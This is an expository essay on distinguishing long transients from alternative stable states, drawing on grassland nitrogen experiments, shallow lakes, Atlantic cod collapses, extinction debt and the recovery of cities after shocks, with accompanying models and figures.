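Nobody mows or burns the Cedar Creek plots, so dead grass piles up, especially under quackgrass. This litter shades the ground, stops seeds from reaching the soil and blocks emerging seedlings. Prairie grasses evolved with fires and grazing bison, which kept litter thin. The European grasses tolerate litter better, and bluegrass can grow through mats of dead quackgrass. Quackgrass may therefore maintain the conditions that favour it. Averaged over the years, plots with more litter had far fewer native species (a correlation of −0.88). This correlation alone does not show that litter kept the natives out, because quackgrass both produces litter and competes with them directly.

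Litter also stores nitrogen. *Long-lasting effects on nitrogen cycling 12 years after treatments cease* (2009) describes Minnesota grassland plots that had received nitrogen for ten years and then none for 12. The plots had retained little of the added nitrogen, but their soil was still releasing nitrogen faster than normal, probably because the litter was rich in it. Soil nitrate is what remains after plants and microbes have taken up what they use, so it can be low while the supply is still high. The loop plotted against soil nitrate is therefore not proof that the driver had returned to its earlier level. As with phosphorus in lake mud, one can count the nitrogen in litter as part of the driver or as a slow variable inside the system.

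In 2004 researchers at Cedar Creek began an experiment to find out which obstacle to recovery mattered most. They raked away litter, sowed grassland species, and added organic carbon, which feeds soil microbes that take up nitrogen. They tried every combination of the three. Over two years, sowing raised the number of species the most. Raking had a small effect of its own and generally made sowing more effective, while carbon did not increase the number of species.

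In *One-time seed addition promotes long-term recovery of plant diversity and productivity*, Portales-Reyes, Ebel and colleagues examined the results 13 years after the treatments. Sowing was the only treatment that still increased diversity. It also made the vegetation more productive and reduced the mass of the two invasive grasses.

A shortage of seed is plausible in other grasslands too. *Long-term nitrogen deposition depletes grassland seed banks* (2015) found that the store of seeds in the soil had not recovered four years after nitrogen additions ended. Isbell and colleagues had doubted this explanation for Cedar Creek, because plots on the outer edge of the experiment, next to species-rich vegetation, contained no more species than plots in the middle. But too little seed may arrive from neighbouring vegetation, or it may land on litter and fail to grow. In Isbell and colleagues'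 data, plots with richer neighbours did contain slightly more species, although the difference was not quite statistically significant.

Sowing removes no nitrogen, so the lasting effect of one sowing is evidence against leftover nitrogen as the main obstacle to recovery. It is weaker evidence about whether the low-diversity state is stable. If there are two stable states, the new plants may have pushed the sown areas past the threshold between them. If the low-diversity state is a saddle, the new plants gave the native species a larger starting population and so shortened the delay before recovery. The sowing took place in the same field as the main experiment, so descendants of those seeds could have contributed to the late recovery that He and colleagues observed.

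### A stable state or a saddle

Francis and colleagues describe two possibilities for Cedar Creek. Either the native and European communities are both stable at low nitrogen, or only the native community is stable and years of fertilizing brought the plots so close to a saddle point that they are still moving slowly past it. Litter could produce either result, depending on how strongly it suppresses the native plants.

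Meyer, Broda and colleagues (2023), in *Nitrogen-Induced Hysteresis in Grassland Biodiversity*, built a model of the first possibility. It follows native plants, European plants, the litter of each, and nitrogen in the soil. The equation for the mass of native plants, *P*ₙ, is

$$\frac{dP_n}{dt} = \left(\frac{g_nN}{h_n+N}\,e^{-b_{nn}L_n-b_{en}L_e}-d_n\right)P_n+s_n$$

The fraction is the natives' growth rate at soil nitrogen level *N*, and the exponential reduces it depending on the amounts of native litter *L*ₙ and European litter *L*ₑ. The last two constants are the death rate *d*ₙ and the supply of seed from outside, *s*ₙ. The European plants follow an equation of the same form. Natives grow faster when nitrogen is scarce, and European plants when it is plentiful.

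Meyer and colleagues simulated a tenfold rise in nitrogen input, from 10 to 100 kilograms per hectare a year. The European plants took over and remained dominant after the input returned to 10, much as at Cedar Creek. In the simulations, a large enough supply of native seed eliminated the European-dominated state. In *The potential for alternative stable states in nutrient-enriched invaded grasslands*, Chisholm, Menge and colleagues had earlier modelled native plants that compete better for nitrogen and exotic plants that compete better for light. Meyer and colleagues say that work suggests shading by the invaders can also prevent natives from recovering.

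The litter model has two stable states only if European litter harms native plants sufficiently more than it harms European ones. Meyer and colleagues assume that it is twice as harmful to natives. They call for experiments that swap litter between the two groups to measure the difference.

In their equations, this number determines whether the European-dominated state is stable. At the background nitrogen input, and without seed from outside, the state is stable if its litter is at least about 13 per cent more harmful to natives than to Europeans. If the difference is only 10 per cent, the state is a saddle, and a few surviving natives would increase by about 7 per cent a year. They would need some 32 years to multiply tenfold, which is as long as anyone has observed the Cedar Creek plots since the fertilizing stopped. With Meyer and colleagues' own value, the natives could not return without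 help from outside seed or chance unless the nitrogen input fell to about 0.2 kilograms per hectare, a fiftieth of the background level. Meyer and colleagues accept that the field results could reflect either a second stable state or a long transient.

Plots that never stopped receiving fertilizer provide some indirect evidence. DeSiervo, Sullivan and colleagues (2023), in *Disturbance alters transience but nutrients determine equilibria during grassland succession*, compared tilled and untilled ground in three Cedar Creek fields over 22 years. After about a decade, the tilled and untilled communities had converged on compositions that depended mainly on the nutrient supply. This suggests a single stable state at each nutrient level. But the analysis left out the plots where fertilizing had stopped, and tilling is a different starting point from ten years of heavy fertilizing. DeSiervo and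 colleagues also infer steady states partly from a slowing rate of change. The heavily fertilized plots in the main experiment would probably have looked steady by that standard a decade or more before they began to recover.

### Park Grass, where the hay goes away

Park Grass is an experiment at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station north of London. Since 1856, researchers there have applied different fertilizers to plots of old pasture, and they cut and remove the grass twice a year. Some plots had received 96 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a year for more than a century. That rate is almost the same as the lowest of the high rates at Cedar Creek, but it was applied for over ten times as long. In 1989 the researchers stopped applying nitrogen to half of each of two such plots but continued to apply the other nutrients.

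Meyer and colleagues note that the number of species then increased considerably within a decade. The plots regained much of their lost diversity, especially where they had received lime, and the Rothamsted researchers found no evidence of a second, low-diversity state on most of the ground. The exception was an unlimed part where ammonium fertilizer had made the soil extremely acid. Diversity recovered very slowly there, but the acidity also changed very slowly, so the conditions for plants had not really returned to normal.

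Cleaner air also helped, as total nitrogen from the atmosphere fell from about 45 kilograms per hectare a year in 1996 to about 21 in 2010 to 2012. Over the same period, the halves still receiving fertilizer gained species largely in parallel with the halves where fertilizing had stopped. The researchers conclude that withholding nitrogen mainly had an effect in the first few years, and that all the plots then responded to the same environmental change. Stopping fertilizer therefore does not fully explain the later part of the rebound. The early part was still much faster than any recovery in the comparable Cedar Creek plots.

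The obvious difference is that Park Grass is cut for hay. Cutting lets light reach the ground and prevents litter from accumulating, which fits the litter explanation. But each harvest also removes nitrogen, and the researchers dry the first cut on the plots, which returns seed to the soil. Park Grass cannot show which of these effects matters most, and its soil, climate and species also differ from Minnesota's. Still, it shows that a century of added nitrogen does not by itself keep species away for decades afterward. Francis and colleagues describe a version of the litter model with regular haying, in which the natives recovered at both low and high nitrogen inputs, although the amount of haying they needed varied.

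### What a late recovery leaves open

If the late rise in species number at Cedar Creek is real, the low-diversity state was not permanent in at least some of the heavily fertilized plots, and reducing nitrogen can eventually be enough to end it. A late rise also fits poorly with a simple slow return to one equilibrium, which would be fastest at the start. If half the gap had closed in 32 years at a constant proportional rate, about 20 per cent would have closed after one decade and 35 per cent after two. But with only nine plots and large swings from year to year, researchers could have missed an early improvement of that size.

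A crawl-by would be expected to produce a long wait followed by a rise. Litter or stored nitrogen might also have declined slowly until it no longer kept the natives out, or the missing species might have taken 20 years to arrive. The second stable state might even have existed for a time and then disappeared, if the background supply of nitrogen fell far enough. None of these explanations requires the low-diversity state to be stable today.

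Plots could also have left a still-stable state by chance. If each of the nine plots independently took 100 years on average to escape, the chance that none would escape in the first 20 years is about one in six, and on average one would escape in the next 12. The average number of species would rise late and incompletely, as He and colleagues report, while most plots remained in the same state. In a crawl-by, every plot would eventually recover, probably starting with those that had kept the most natives. It might be possible to distinguish these cases from the histories of individual plots, but not from the nine-plot average.

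Longer records do not always show a late recovery. Isbell and colleagues cite a mountain grassland in the Czech Republic that people had fertilized for at least two centuries. Its species composition remained stable for more than six decades after they stopped. That is twice as long as the Cedar Creek record, but if the Czech grassland's native species increased by only 1 per cent a year from very small numbers, 60 years would still be too short to detect a recovery.

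Isbell and colleagues note that managers may want to intervene whether a grassland's recovery is impossible or just very slow, so restoration may not require knowing which is true. Francis and colleagues add that doing little or nothing is an option only in a long transient.

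## Lakes and fisheries watched for decades after a change

Studies of lakes and fish stocks rarely have controls. Researchers record what happens after a drought, a phosphorus cut or a fishing ban, while the weather and much else keep changing. Several well-known field examples of long transients are based on such records.

### Dutch lakes after low water

In the autumn of 1998 the Rhine fell low enough to expose much of the bed of some small lakes on its Dutch floodplain. In *Long Transients Near the Ghost of a Stable State*, Van Geest, Coops and colleagues followed 70 of these lakes from 1999 to 2004. Each summer they estimated by eye how much of each lake had underwater plants, and counted a lake as plant-rich if plants covered at least 20 per cent of it.

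In 1999, 63 per cent of the lakes were plant-rich. Hardly any dried out over the next four years, and by 2003 the plant-rich share had fallen to 28 per cent. That autumn the river dropped to its lowest level since measurements began in 1824, and 39 per cent of the lakes lost at least half their water surface. The next summer, 54 per cent were plant-rich.

The lakes turned murky at very different speeds. Some lost their plants within a year, while others took several years. Of the 44 or so lakes that were plant-rich in 1999, 28 had lost their plants by 2003. The remaining 16 apparently kept them throughout, so they may have had a stable clear state or just been slower to turn murky.

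Van Geest and colleagues explain the slow cases with a ghost. In their model, *V* is plant cover, *E* is the murkiness of the water and *E*₀ is how murky the lake would be without plants. With their constants, and time in days, it is

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=0.05\,V\left(1-V\,\frac{16+E^4}{16}\right),\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=0.1\,E\left(1-\frac{E}{E_0}\cdot\frac{0.2+V}{0.2}\right)$$

Murky water reduces plant cover, and plants clear the water. The model has two stable states when *E*₀ is between about 5.15 and 7.29, and only a murky one when *E*₀ is higher. Van Geest and colleagues assume that many of the nutrient-rich floodplain lakes have an *E*₀ above this range. Low water lets plants take over in these lakes, which then linger near the ghost of the clear state before returning to the murky one.

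The difficulty is that plants persist for years only if the lake is very close to the fold. At an *E*₀ of 7.5, about 3 per cent past the fold, a lake that starts full of plants keeps them for roughly a year. At 8, which Van Geest and colleagues give as an example for these lakes, the plants last about five months. For them to last four years, *E*₀ would have to be within about 0.3 per cent of the fold. The model has no winter, but even if plants and water changed during only half of each year, the margin would be about 1 per cent. Slower growth rates would make the plants last longer in every case, but the researchers did not fit the rates to the lakes.

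They also simulated fluctuating water levels, and the model lake then had long plant-rich spells at irregular intervals. A ghost only partly explains these spells, because near the fold a small drop in water level temporarily restores the clear equilibrium, and the simulated fluctuations were much larger than that.

Another possible explanation is the loss of fish. Low water kills the bream that stir up mud, and a lake might stay clear until they return. Van Geest and colleagues doubt that bream had trouble reaching the lakes, because the river flooded almost all of them every winter. But they note that bream avoid dense plants, and in a group of connected Belgian lakes, fish had not recovered two years after a drawdown although they could swim in. If plants keep fish away, the fish are part of the feedback that creates the ghost attractor. But the lakes would also turn murky at different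 times, without any ghost attractor, if fish simply reached some sooner than others. Van Geest and colleagues had no data on returning fish, so they could not tell which explanation was right. Small lakes did stay plant-rich for longer, as they had expected, but that could also be because fish have more trouble finding them.

### Phosphorus stored in the mud

Lakes can take even longer to respond to a cut in phosphorus. Francis and colleagues cite a review by Fastner and colleagues in which cuts succeeded in all eight European and American lakes, after 5 to 30 years. None of these lakes stayed degraded permanently under its lower phosphorus input, but because every lake in the review recovered, we can't tell from it how many other lakes never recover.

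Stored phosphorus can produce such delays without a second stable state, because the mud goes on releasing it after the outside supply falls. If *W* is the phosphorus in the water and *S* the phosphorus in the mud, a minimal model is

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=L-(f+s)W+kS,\qquad \frac{dS}{dt}=sW-(k+b)S$$

*L* is the phosphorus input from outside the lake, and the other letters are the rates at which phosphorus flows out of the lake (*f*), settles (*s*), returns from the mud (*k*) and is permanently buried (*b*). The equations are linear, so each input has exactly one equilibrium.

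Suppose *f* and *s* are each 2 a year, *k* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.02, and managers cut the input by 75 per cent after many years of pollution. Phosphorus in the water falls to 56 per cent of its old level within a year, because the outside supply has dropped. It then declines slowly, to 41 per cent after ten years and 33 per cent after 20, approaching 25 per cent. If plants can return only below 40 per cent, the lake stays murky for 11 years and may then clear quickly. An observer who measured only the outside input and the murkiness could mistake this delayed clearing for a ghost or for an escape from a second stable state.

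Measuring phosphorus in the water would reveal the slow decline, but other slow variables are harder to track. *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns* (Davidson, Sayer and colleagues, 2023) lists long-lived fish, buried seeds and the structure of the mud. Mud can become too soft or too rich in organic matter for plants to take root or germinate. The paper cites long-term studies in which fish and plants responded 10 to 15 years after nutrient levels changed.

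### Nine hundred lakes averaged over years

Davidson and colleagues think slow, gradual responses describe shallow lakes better than alternative stable states. They collected data from 902 lakes, 780 in Denmark and 122 in the north-eastern United States, and compared nutrients in the water with chlorophyll-a, a pigment that indicates how much algae there is. Weather and fish can obscure the relationship in a single summer. When the data are averaged over several years, the lakes should fall into two groups if there are two stable states, and cluster around one line if there are not.

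The lakes' data clustered around one line relating chlorophyll to phosphorus. Across all the lakes, phosphorus explained 44 per cent of the variation in chlorophyll in single summers. In the 99 lakes with enough data for five-year averages, it explained 70 per cent of the variation in single summers and 83 per cent in the averages. Neither the chlorophyll values nor their deviations from the line formed two groups. Davidson and colleagues also applied their tests to simulated lakes with and without two stable states, and the real data resembled the simulations without two stable states.

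The test was weakest in the range of nutrients where two states are most likely, because only 27 lakes there had five-year averages. In the simulations, murky lakes also had almost four times as much chlorophyll as clear lakes at a typical nitrogen level, so the tests might have missed a smaller difference between states.

A more basic problem is that phosphorus in the water includes the phosphorus inside the algae. In Scheffer's lake equation, the clear and murky states with the same phosphorus input from outside differ in how much phosphorus the algae hold. A graph of algae against phosphorus in the water could therefore show a single line even if every lake had two stable states. The findings are stronger evidence against theories that treat phosphorus in the water as the driver, as Ibelings and colleagues did when describing hysteresis in Lake Veluwe.

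If Davidson and colleagues are right, ghosts should be uncommon in shallow lakes too, since a ghost requires feedback almost strong enough to create a second stable state. But their tests could not detect ghosts directly. Simulated lakes that occasionally entered a short-lived alternative state gave much the same results as those that never did.

Their review of fish removals is more damaging to the older view. Murky lakes often cleared dramatically after managers removed fish, but where nutrients stayed high, they gradually became murky again over 5 to 10 years. Anyone who stopped monitoring these lakes after three years would have recorded a permanent success. Ecologists had taken the initial clearing as evidence that a push could move a lake into a second stable state.

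### The Scotian Shelf after the cod collapse

Cod and other large bottom-dwelling fish collapsed on the Scotian Shelf, off Canada's east coast, around the start of the 1990s. Strict fishing limits did not bring them back. Ken Frank, a government scientist, had expected some recovery after four or five years. Dalhousie University's *A dose of optimism for Atlantic cod* (2011) reports that he and other researchers had come to worry that the ecosystem was "stuck in an alternate state".

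Frank, Petrie and colleagues (2011), in *Transient dynamics of an altered large marine ecosystem*, concluded that it was not. Without their predators, herring and other forage fish (small fish that eat plankton) had increased to 900 per cent above their levels before the collapse. They ate cod eggs and young cod, which kept the cod scarce. Eventually the forage fish ran short of plankton and declined. Animal plankton then increased, followed by large predatory fish. Frank and colleagues described this as a return towards the earlier ecosystem. In their table of long transients, Hastings and colleagues list the period of abundant forage fish as a 20-year regime, followed by one dominated by seabed fish.

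The cod have not returned. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Maritimes Summer Ecosystem Research Vessel Survey Trends on the Scotian Shelf* (2026) compares recent catches in research trawls with those since 1970. For the eastern shelf, where Frank and colleagues worked, the averages for 2023 to 2025 were:

| Fish | Share of long-term average |
|---|---|
| White hake | 11% |
| Atlantic cod | 20% |
| American plaice | 33% |
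| Haddock | 43% |
| Redfish | 218% |
| Halibut (whole shelf) | 276% |

The redfish figure is probably too high, because the trawl used before 1982 caught fewer of them. The total amount of bottom-dwelling fish also varies by area. On the central shelf, every survey since 2019 has found less than any survey before 2019. Farther east, the total is near the top of its range for the past two decades, but most of it is redfish.

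The forage-fish boom may still have been a transient, since a transient can end in a different state from the one the system started in. But the forecast that the old ecosystem would return has so far been wrong for its most important species.

Researchers also dispute what happened during the boom. *Towards a more balanced view of marine ecosystems* (2012) questions whether the loss of cod caused the changes further down the food web, and proposes climate instead. Others suggested that part of the apparent boom arose because small fish moved closer to the seabed once the cod had gone, where research trawls caught more of them. According to ICES's *Irruptive prey dynamics following the groundfish collapse in the Northwest Atlantic*, the researchers who had proposed the boom reanalysed the data for herring and sand lance, found no such movement in response to cod, and concluded that the increase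 was real.

Cod are also still under fishing pressure in some areas. On the western shelf and in the Bay of Fundy, the spawning stock is 24 per cent of the level below which the government considers it critically low, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *4X5Y Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment in 2024* (2026). Boats fishing for cod and similar species landed 466 tonnes of cod in the 2024–2025 season. Lobster boats accidentally catch about 660 tonnes more a year, and between a quarter and all of those fish die.

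Even if the deliberate catch ended, the assessment gives a 39 to 58 per cent chance that the spawning stock would shrink between 2025 and 2027. Its estimate of natural mortality implies that only about 29 per cent of cod aged five or more would survive a year without any fishing. This high death rate could come from a driver outside the stock that has not returned to its earlier level, or from the cod's own scarcity, in which case it is part of a feedback that could keep them scarce.

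### Do collapsed cod stocks show hysteresis?

Sguotti, Otto and colleagues (2019), in *Catastrophic dynamics limit Atlantic cod recovery*, argue that feedback of this kind matters. They fitted cod records with a cusp model, whose core is the equation

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\alpha+\beta x-x^3$$

Here *x* is the rescaled size of the stock, and *α* and *β* depend on outside conditions such as fishing and sea temperature. With *β* = 1, this is the equation Berglund and Gentz analysed. The stock has two stable states when 27*α*² is less than 4*β*³. Temperature can therefore determine whether reduced fishing leads to a gradual recovery, a sudden one or none.

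*Resilience assessment in complex natural systems* applies this method to cod in the north-east Arctic. Heavy fishing had pushed the stock into a stable low state. Fishing pressure fell after 2007 while the sea warmed, and around 2009 the stock shifted to a high state. *Tipping point realized in cod fishery* uses a cusp model to look for hysteresis in western Baltic cod, but says field data alone can rarely demonstrate alternative stable states.

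The usual way of fitting a cusp model assumes that the stock has had time to settle under each year's conditions, which is least likely for recovering stocks. If a stock has a single equilibrium and closes 5 per cent of the remaining gap each year after fishing stops, it needs about 14 years to get halfway there. Each of those years adds a point with little fishing and few fish, and on a graph these points look like a second stable state. In the Arctic study, the cusp model fitted better than a straight-line model, but that comparison does not rule out a slow recovery.

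Cod also provide direct evidence of feedback. *Allee effects and the Allee-effect zone in northwest Atlantic cod* (Perälä, Hutchings and Kuparinen, 2022) reports strong evidence of an Allee effect off Newfoundland, in which each fish contributes less to population growth when fish are scarce. *Increased natural mortality at low abundance can generate an Allee effect* shows that higher death rates in small stocks can be enough to cause one. In the southern Gulf of St. Lawrence, the natural mortality of cod more than tripled during and after the stock's decline.

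An Allee effect can produce alternative stable states or only a long transient, depending on its strength. If growth turns negative below some population size, that size is an unstable equilibrium, and a stock below it will not recover without help. If growth only slows, the stock has a single stable state and a long transient. Suppose a stock needs to grow tenfold. This takes 24 years at 10 per cent a year and 231 years at 1 per cent, while at minus 1 per cent the stock never recovers. As with the rare invading plant, the last two rates would be hard to distinguish in a 30-year record.

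Neighbouring cod stocks have fared very differently. Northern cod, off Newfoundland and Labrador, fell by an estimated 99 per cent between 1962 and 1992. By 2025 the spawning stock was twice the critical level, according to *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (Fisheries and Oceans Canada, 2025). The government has since placed the stock in the "healthy zone" and raised quotas by 55 per cent (VOCM, *DFO says Northern Cod in 'Healthy Zone,' Quotas Increased in 2J-3KL*, 2026). But cod off southern Newfoundland are at their lowest level on record, with no sign of recovery (Fagan, *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History*, 2026). The northern Gulf of St. Lawrence stock is at 30 per cent of its critical level and has been below that level since 1990, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026).

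The improved outlook for northern cod partly reflects a change in how the government measures recovery. Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* attributes the upgrade largely to a lower critical level and a higher estimate of the spawning stock, rather than to more fish. A stock can therefore stop being classified as "collapsed" even if its size has barely changed. Judging whether a stock has recovered requires using the same benchmark throughout the record.

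### Extinction debt

After habitat loss, an apparently safe state can be transient. When people clear part of a forest, many species survive in the rest, but it may be too small to support all of them permanently. Old trees can live for another century where none of their seedlings survive, and small animal populations may shrink gradually or disappear in a run of bad years. Ecologists call the losses still to come an extinction debt.

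By a common rule of thumb, the number of species an area can hold is proportional to the fourth root of its size. Halving a habitat with 100 species would then leave room for 84. If the 16 excess species die out slowly, with half of those remaining lost every 50 years, only about four will have gone after 20 years. A survey at that point would find 96 species, which would suggest that halving the habitat had done little harm.

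Hastings and colleagues list delayed extinctions (extinction debts) in plants, birds, fish and lichens that lasted from 1 to 100 years, often for 20 to 100 generations or more. They also list streams in North Carolina where past habitat still influenced which fish and invertebrates were present 40 years later, after restoration, so delays can hide recovery as well as damage.

An extinction debt gives people time to act, because restoring the habitat can save species that are still present, but the damage is reversible only during this slow period.

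An extinction debt is difficult to disprove. If the species survive for 50 years, a defender of the forecast can say that the extinctions will take longer. The forecast is testable only if it includes a time limit, or if researchers compare the habitat with similar fragments that have been isolated for much longer.

### Labels applied afterwards

Researchers classified most of these cases as long transients only after seeing the data. Francis and colleagues acknowledge that transient behaviour is often not apparent until the shift has happened. By then, it is easy to choose a model with a ghost or a saddle that reproduces the delay, and the fit does little to rule out other models that might have done as well.

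The table by Hastings and colleagues has 13 entries, including the Dutch lakes, the Scotian Shelf and extinction debt. It gives the pattern and duration of each, but not the mechanism or the evidence against other explanations. The evidence for a long transient is stronger in the flour beetle experiments, which had replicate cultures, constant conditions and a fitted model with a saddle. In the Dutch lakes, nobody measured the returning fish. On the Scotian Shelf, climate, natural mortality and accidental catches remain possible explanations for the missing cod.

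Field conditions also rarely stay constant, although the definition by Morozov and colleagues requires them to. River levels rose and fell during the Dutch study, and nutrients, temperature and fishing changed in many of the other records. A shift may therefore be a delayed response to an old change or a prompt response to a new one.

The same criticism applies to alternative stable states, which researchers have often inferred from records that had already stopped changing. Forecasts are a better test of either explanation. Frank and colleagues made one when they described the Scotian Shelf as returning to its earlier structure, but the cod have not recovered as forecast. This does not prove that the shelf has a second stable state, because the cod may be recovering too slowly to notice or still dying from causes that the fishing limits did not address.

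## Cities and labour markets after large shocks

Economists face the same problem under other names. Allen and Donaldson (2022), in *Persistence and path dependence*, define persistence as the long decay of a temporary change, and path dependence as a permanent effect, where a temporary change sends the economy towards a different steady state. Only path dependence therefore requires more than one steady state. Economists also have better data than many ecologists, because censuses follow hundreds of towns for decades and some shocks have a known date and size.

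### Japanese cities after the bombing

In the Second World War, American bombers targeted 66 Japanese cities and destroyed about half of the built-up area in the typical one. Most other cities were almost untouched, some for reasons unrelated to their prospects. The Americans spared Kyoto because of its historical importance, and Niigata to keep it as a possible target for an atomic bomb. The bombing was also clearly temporary and left the rivers and plains where they were, so in terms of Scheffer's marble, it pushed some marbles hard without reshaping the surface.

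Davis and Weinstein, in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, used this to test whether city sizes recover. They measured each of 303 cities as a share of Japan's population and assumed that a city's deviation *e* from its normal share (in logarithms) follows

$$e_{t+1} = \rho\,e_t + v_{t+1}$$

where *v* is a new shock and *ρ* is the fraction of the old deviation that carries over. If *ρ* is 1, every shock is permanent. If it is below 1, shocks fade. Standard tests usually can't tell a *ρ* slightly below 1 from 1, because nobody observes the shocks themselves. Davis and Weinstein could get round this. They estimated how much of each city's population change between 1940 and 1947 came from deaths and destroyed buildings, then checked how much of that change the following years reversed.

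After allowing for pre-war growth, Davis and Weinstein found that bombed cities had recovered about 76 per cent of the loss by 1960 and 103 per cent by 1965. The 1965 figure has a standard error of 16 percentage points, so up to about 29 per cent of the shock could have remained. Even then, the half-life would be about ten years, which is far from permanent. They acknowledge that a small part of the loss could still be permanent. Because they used population shares, their test cannot detect losses common to all cities.

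The bombed cities may have recovered simply because refugees returned home. In the average bombed city, about 1 per cent of the population died, and many survivors had family and friends to return to. This explains the recovery of Hiroshima and Nagasaki less well, since the bombs immediately killed about 21 per cent of residents in Hiroshima and 8.5 per cent in Nagasaki. Yet both cities returned to their prewar growth trends, Hiroshima somewhat later than most.

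Recovery doesn't prove that there is only one equilibrium, because the shock may have been too small to push a city into another. Davis and Weinstein (2008), in *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, therefore used data on manufacturing in 114 cities to look for a threshold among the hardest-hit places. Suppose a city's share of an industry falls from 10 to 4 per cent. If there is only one equilibrium, the share should climb back to 10 per cent, but if there is a second, lower one, it might stop at 6, while places with smaller losses recover fully.

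The data on bombed cities showed no convincing sign of more than one equilibrium. A model with one equilibrium narrowly fitted best for total manufacturing and for data on eight separate industries. For population, a model with two equilibria scored slightly better, but its estimates implied that bombed cities ended up larger, which is inconsistent with a collapse to a lower state.

The test assumes that recovery was over by 1969, so a city that was still recovering would look like one that had settled at a lower level. Unfinished recovery therefore biases the test towards finding several equilibria, and Davis and Weinstein reasonably argue that failing to find them is stronger evidence for a single equilibrium. In the industry data, about a third of the shock seemed to remain after 21 years, so some recovery may have been unfinished. Excluding Hiroshima reduced this share to about a quarter,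 which was not significantly different from zero. Davis and Weinstein also had to assume that every city and industry had its threshold at the same proportional loss, and they had too few observations to test the industries one by one.

A city's fast and complete recovery does not rule out alternative stable states. The atomic bomb destroyed almost every structure within 2 kilometres of Hiroshima's centre, while parts of the outskirts gained people, so the old centre became the emptiest part of the city. It recovered within five years. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* finds that explaining this recovery requires strong benefits from being near other people and firms, and that benefits this strong also create another equilibrium in which the centre never recovers. In the paper's model, people went back partly because they expected others to do so.

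According to Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, West German cities recovered from Allied bombing much as Japanese cities did, but East German cities diverged. The eastern pattern is not strong evidence of a second equilibrium, because East Germany also acquired a new economic system, a change in the driver.

### Towns that outlived their portages

A shock can also remove a town's original economic purpose without destroying its buildings. In *Portage and Path Dependence*, Bleakley and Lin (2012) studied American towns that grew up at portages, where rapids or a gap between waterways forced traders to carry their goods overland. In Richmond, Virginia, for example, upstream tobacco growers sent their crop to the falls of the James River, where ocean-going ships could collect it. This trade attracted merchants and then financial services. The towns remained after canals and railways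 made the portages obsolete in the nineteenth century.

Bleakley and Lin mainly studied rivers crossing the fall line, the boundary between the upland Piedmont and the coastal plain in the eastern and southern United States. The portage distinguished the crossing from other places along the same river. In 2000, counties within 15 miles of a crossing were about two and a half times as densely populated as otherwise comparable ones. Density was also higher where the river drained a larger area upstream, which fits the portage explanation because more land upstream once meant more trade. Augusta, Georgia, has a large area upstream. Louisville, at the falls of the next river to the south-west, has a small one and is now about a tenth of Augusta's size, although it was briefly the state capital.

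Portage towns could also stay large for a while because they are returning slowly to a lower density. If crowding always outweighs the benefits of living near other people, each place has one long-run density and a portage town should shrink towards it. This may take a long time, because people don't quickly abandon usable houses and railways. If the benefits are strong enough, a place may have two long-run densities. The old investments then only need to keep people there until the town's population is itself enough reason to stay, and the town can remain large even if those investments later wear out completely.

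Bleakley and Lin looked for the decline in portage towns' relative density that a slow return would produce, and found none. The ratio of density at portage sites to density elsewhere was about 1.6 times as large in 1950–2000 as in 1790–1870. From about 1930 onwards, portage towns grew much like other places of the same density. A slow return should also leave a surplus of whatever is holding people in place. If that were old housing, homes should have been more plentiful and cheaper in portage towns than in equally dense places, but they weren't. Only a small fraction of the housing in portage towns dated from before the portages became obsolete.

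This is better evidence for path dependence than the survival of the towns alone. It is still indirect, as Bleakley and Lin acknowledge, because nobody can observe the same site in both equilibria. They also cannot rule out a large, durable asset they did not measure. A general shift towards city living could also have hidden a decline, although comparing portage towns with other dense places should remove most of that effect.

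The American and Japanese results are compatible because they concern different kinds of shock. Bombing shrank Japanese cities but left the advantages of their sites intact, whereas the railways removed an advantage of the American sites and left the towns in place. The American case is closer to cutting a lake's phosphorus and waiting for the lake to respond. Bleakley and Lin add that natural sites probably differ more in mountainous Japan than in the flat regions they studied. Where geography leaves few good sites for a large city, history has less influence on where one grows.

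### When a shock fades and when it decides the outcome

*What Future for History Dependence in Spatial Economics?* (2020) concludes that history sometimes matters for where cities are and how large they grow, and calls for better evidence on when it does. Allen and Donaldson's model gives conditions for this. In each generation, young adults choose where to live according to wages, amenities, moving costs and personal taste. The population *L* of place *i* then follows

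$$L_{i,t}^{\,1-\theta c}=K_i\,L_{i,t-1}^{\,\theta h}\sum_j m_{ji}\,L_{j,t-1}$$

Here *K* measures the place's natural advantages and *m* measures how easily people can move there from each place *j*. The number *θ* is larger when people respond more strongly to differences in living standards. The parameter *c* is the effect of the present population on how attractive a place is, and it is negative if crowding dominates. The parameter *h* is the effect of the previous generation's population, and it is positive if people leave behind useful things such as houses and roads.

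If *θc* is below 1, the model has one stable path from any starting point. If *c* + *h* is also negative, the economy has only one steady state and every temporary shock fades. If *c* + *h* is instead positive, some geographies have several steady states, and a temporary shock can determine which one the economy reaches. Allen and Donaldson stress that *c* and *h* play different roles. Even when people in every generation have a single best choice given what they inherited, that inheritance can determine which of several long-run outcomes the economy moves towards.

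Two towns with identical natural advantages show how thin the line can be. Suppose that when the towns are equal in size, a fraction *p* of each generation moves from one to the other. If one town gets a small lead, the equation implies that the fraction of the lead carried over to the next generation is

$$\rho=\frac{1-2p+\theta h}{1-\theta c}$$

Take *θ* = 4, *c* = −0.25 and *p* = 5 per cent, which are illustrative values and not estimates. The results depend on *h* as follows:

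| Effect of past population, *h* | Lead carried over per generation | Final sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 85% | Equal |
| 0.27 | 99% | Equal |
| 0.28 | 101% | One town about 3 times as large |
| 0.30 | 105% | One town about 13 times as large |

At 0.27 the lead takes about 69 generations to halve. At 0.28 it never closes, but it grows by only 1 per cent in the first generation. No census could distinguish the two pairs of towns, even though one pair ends up equal and the other does not. Migration matters as much as inheritance. If 7 per cent of each generation moved instead of 5, the towns would end up equal even at 0.28.

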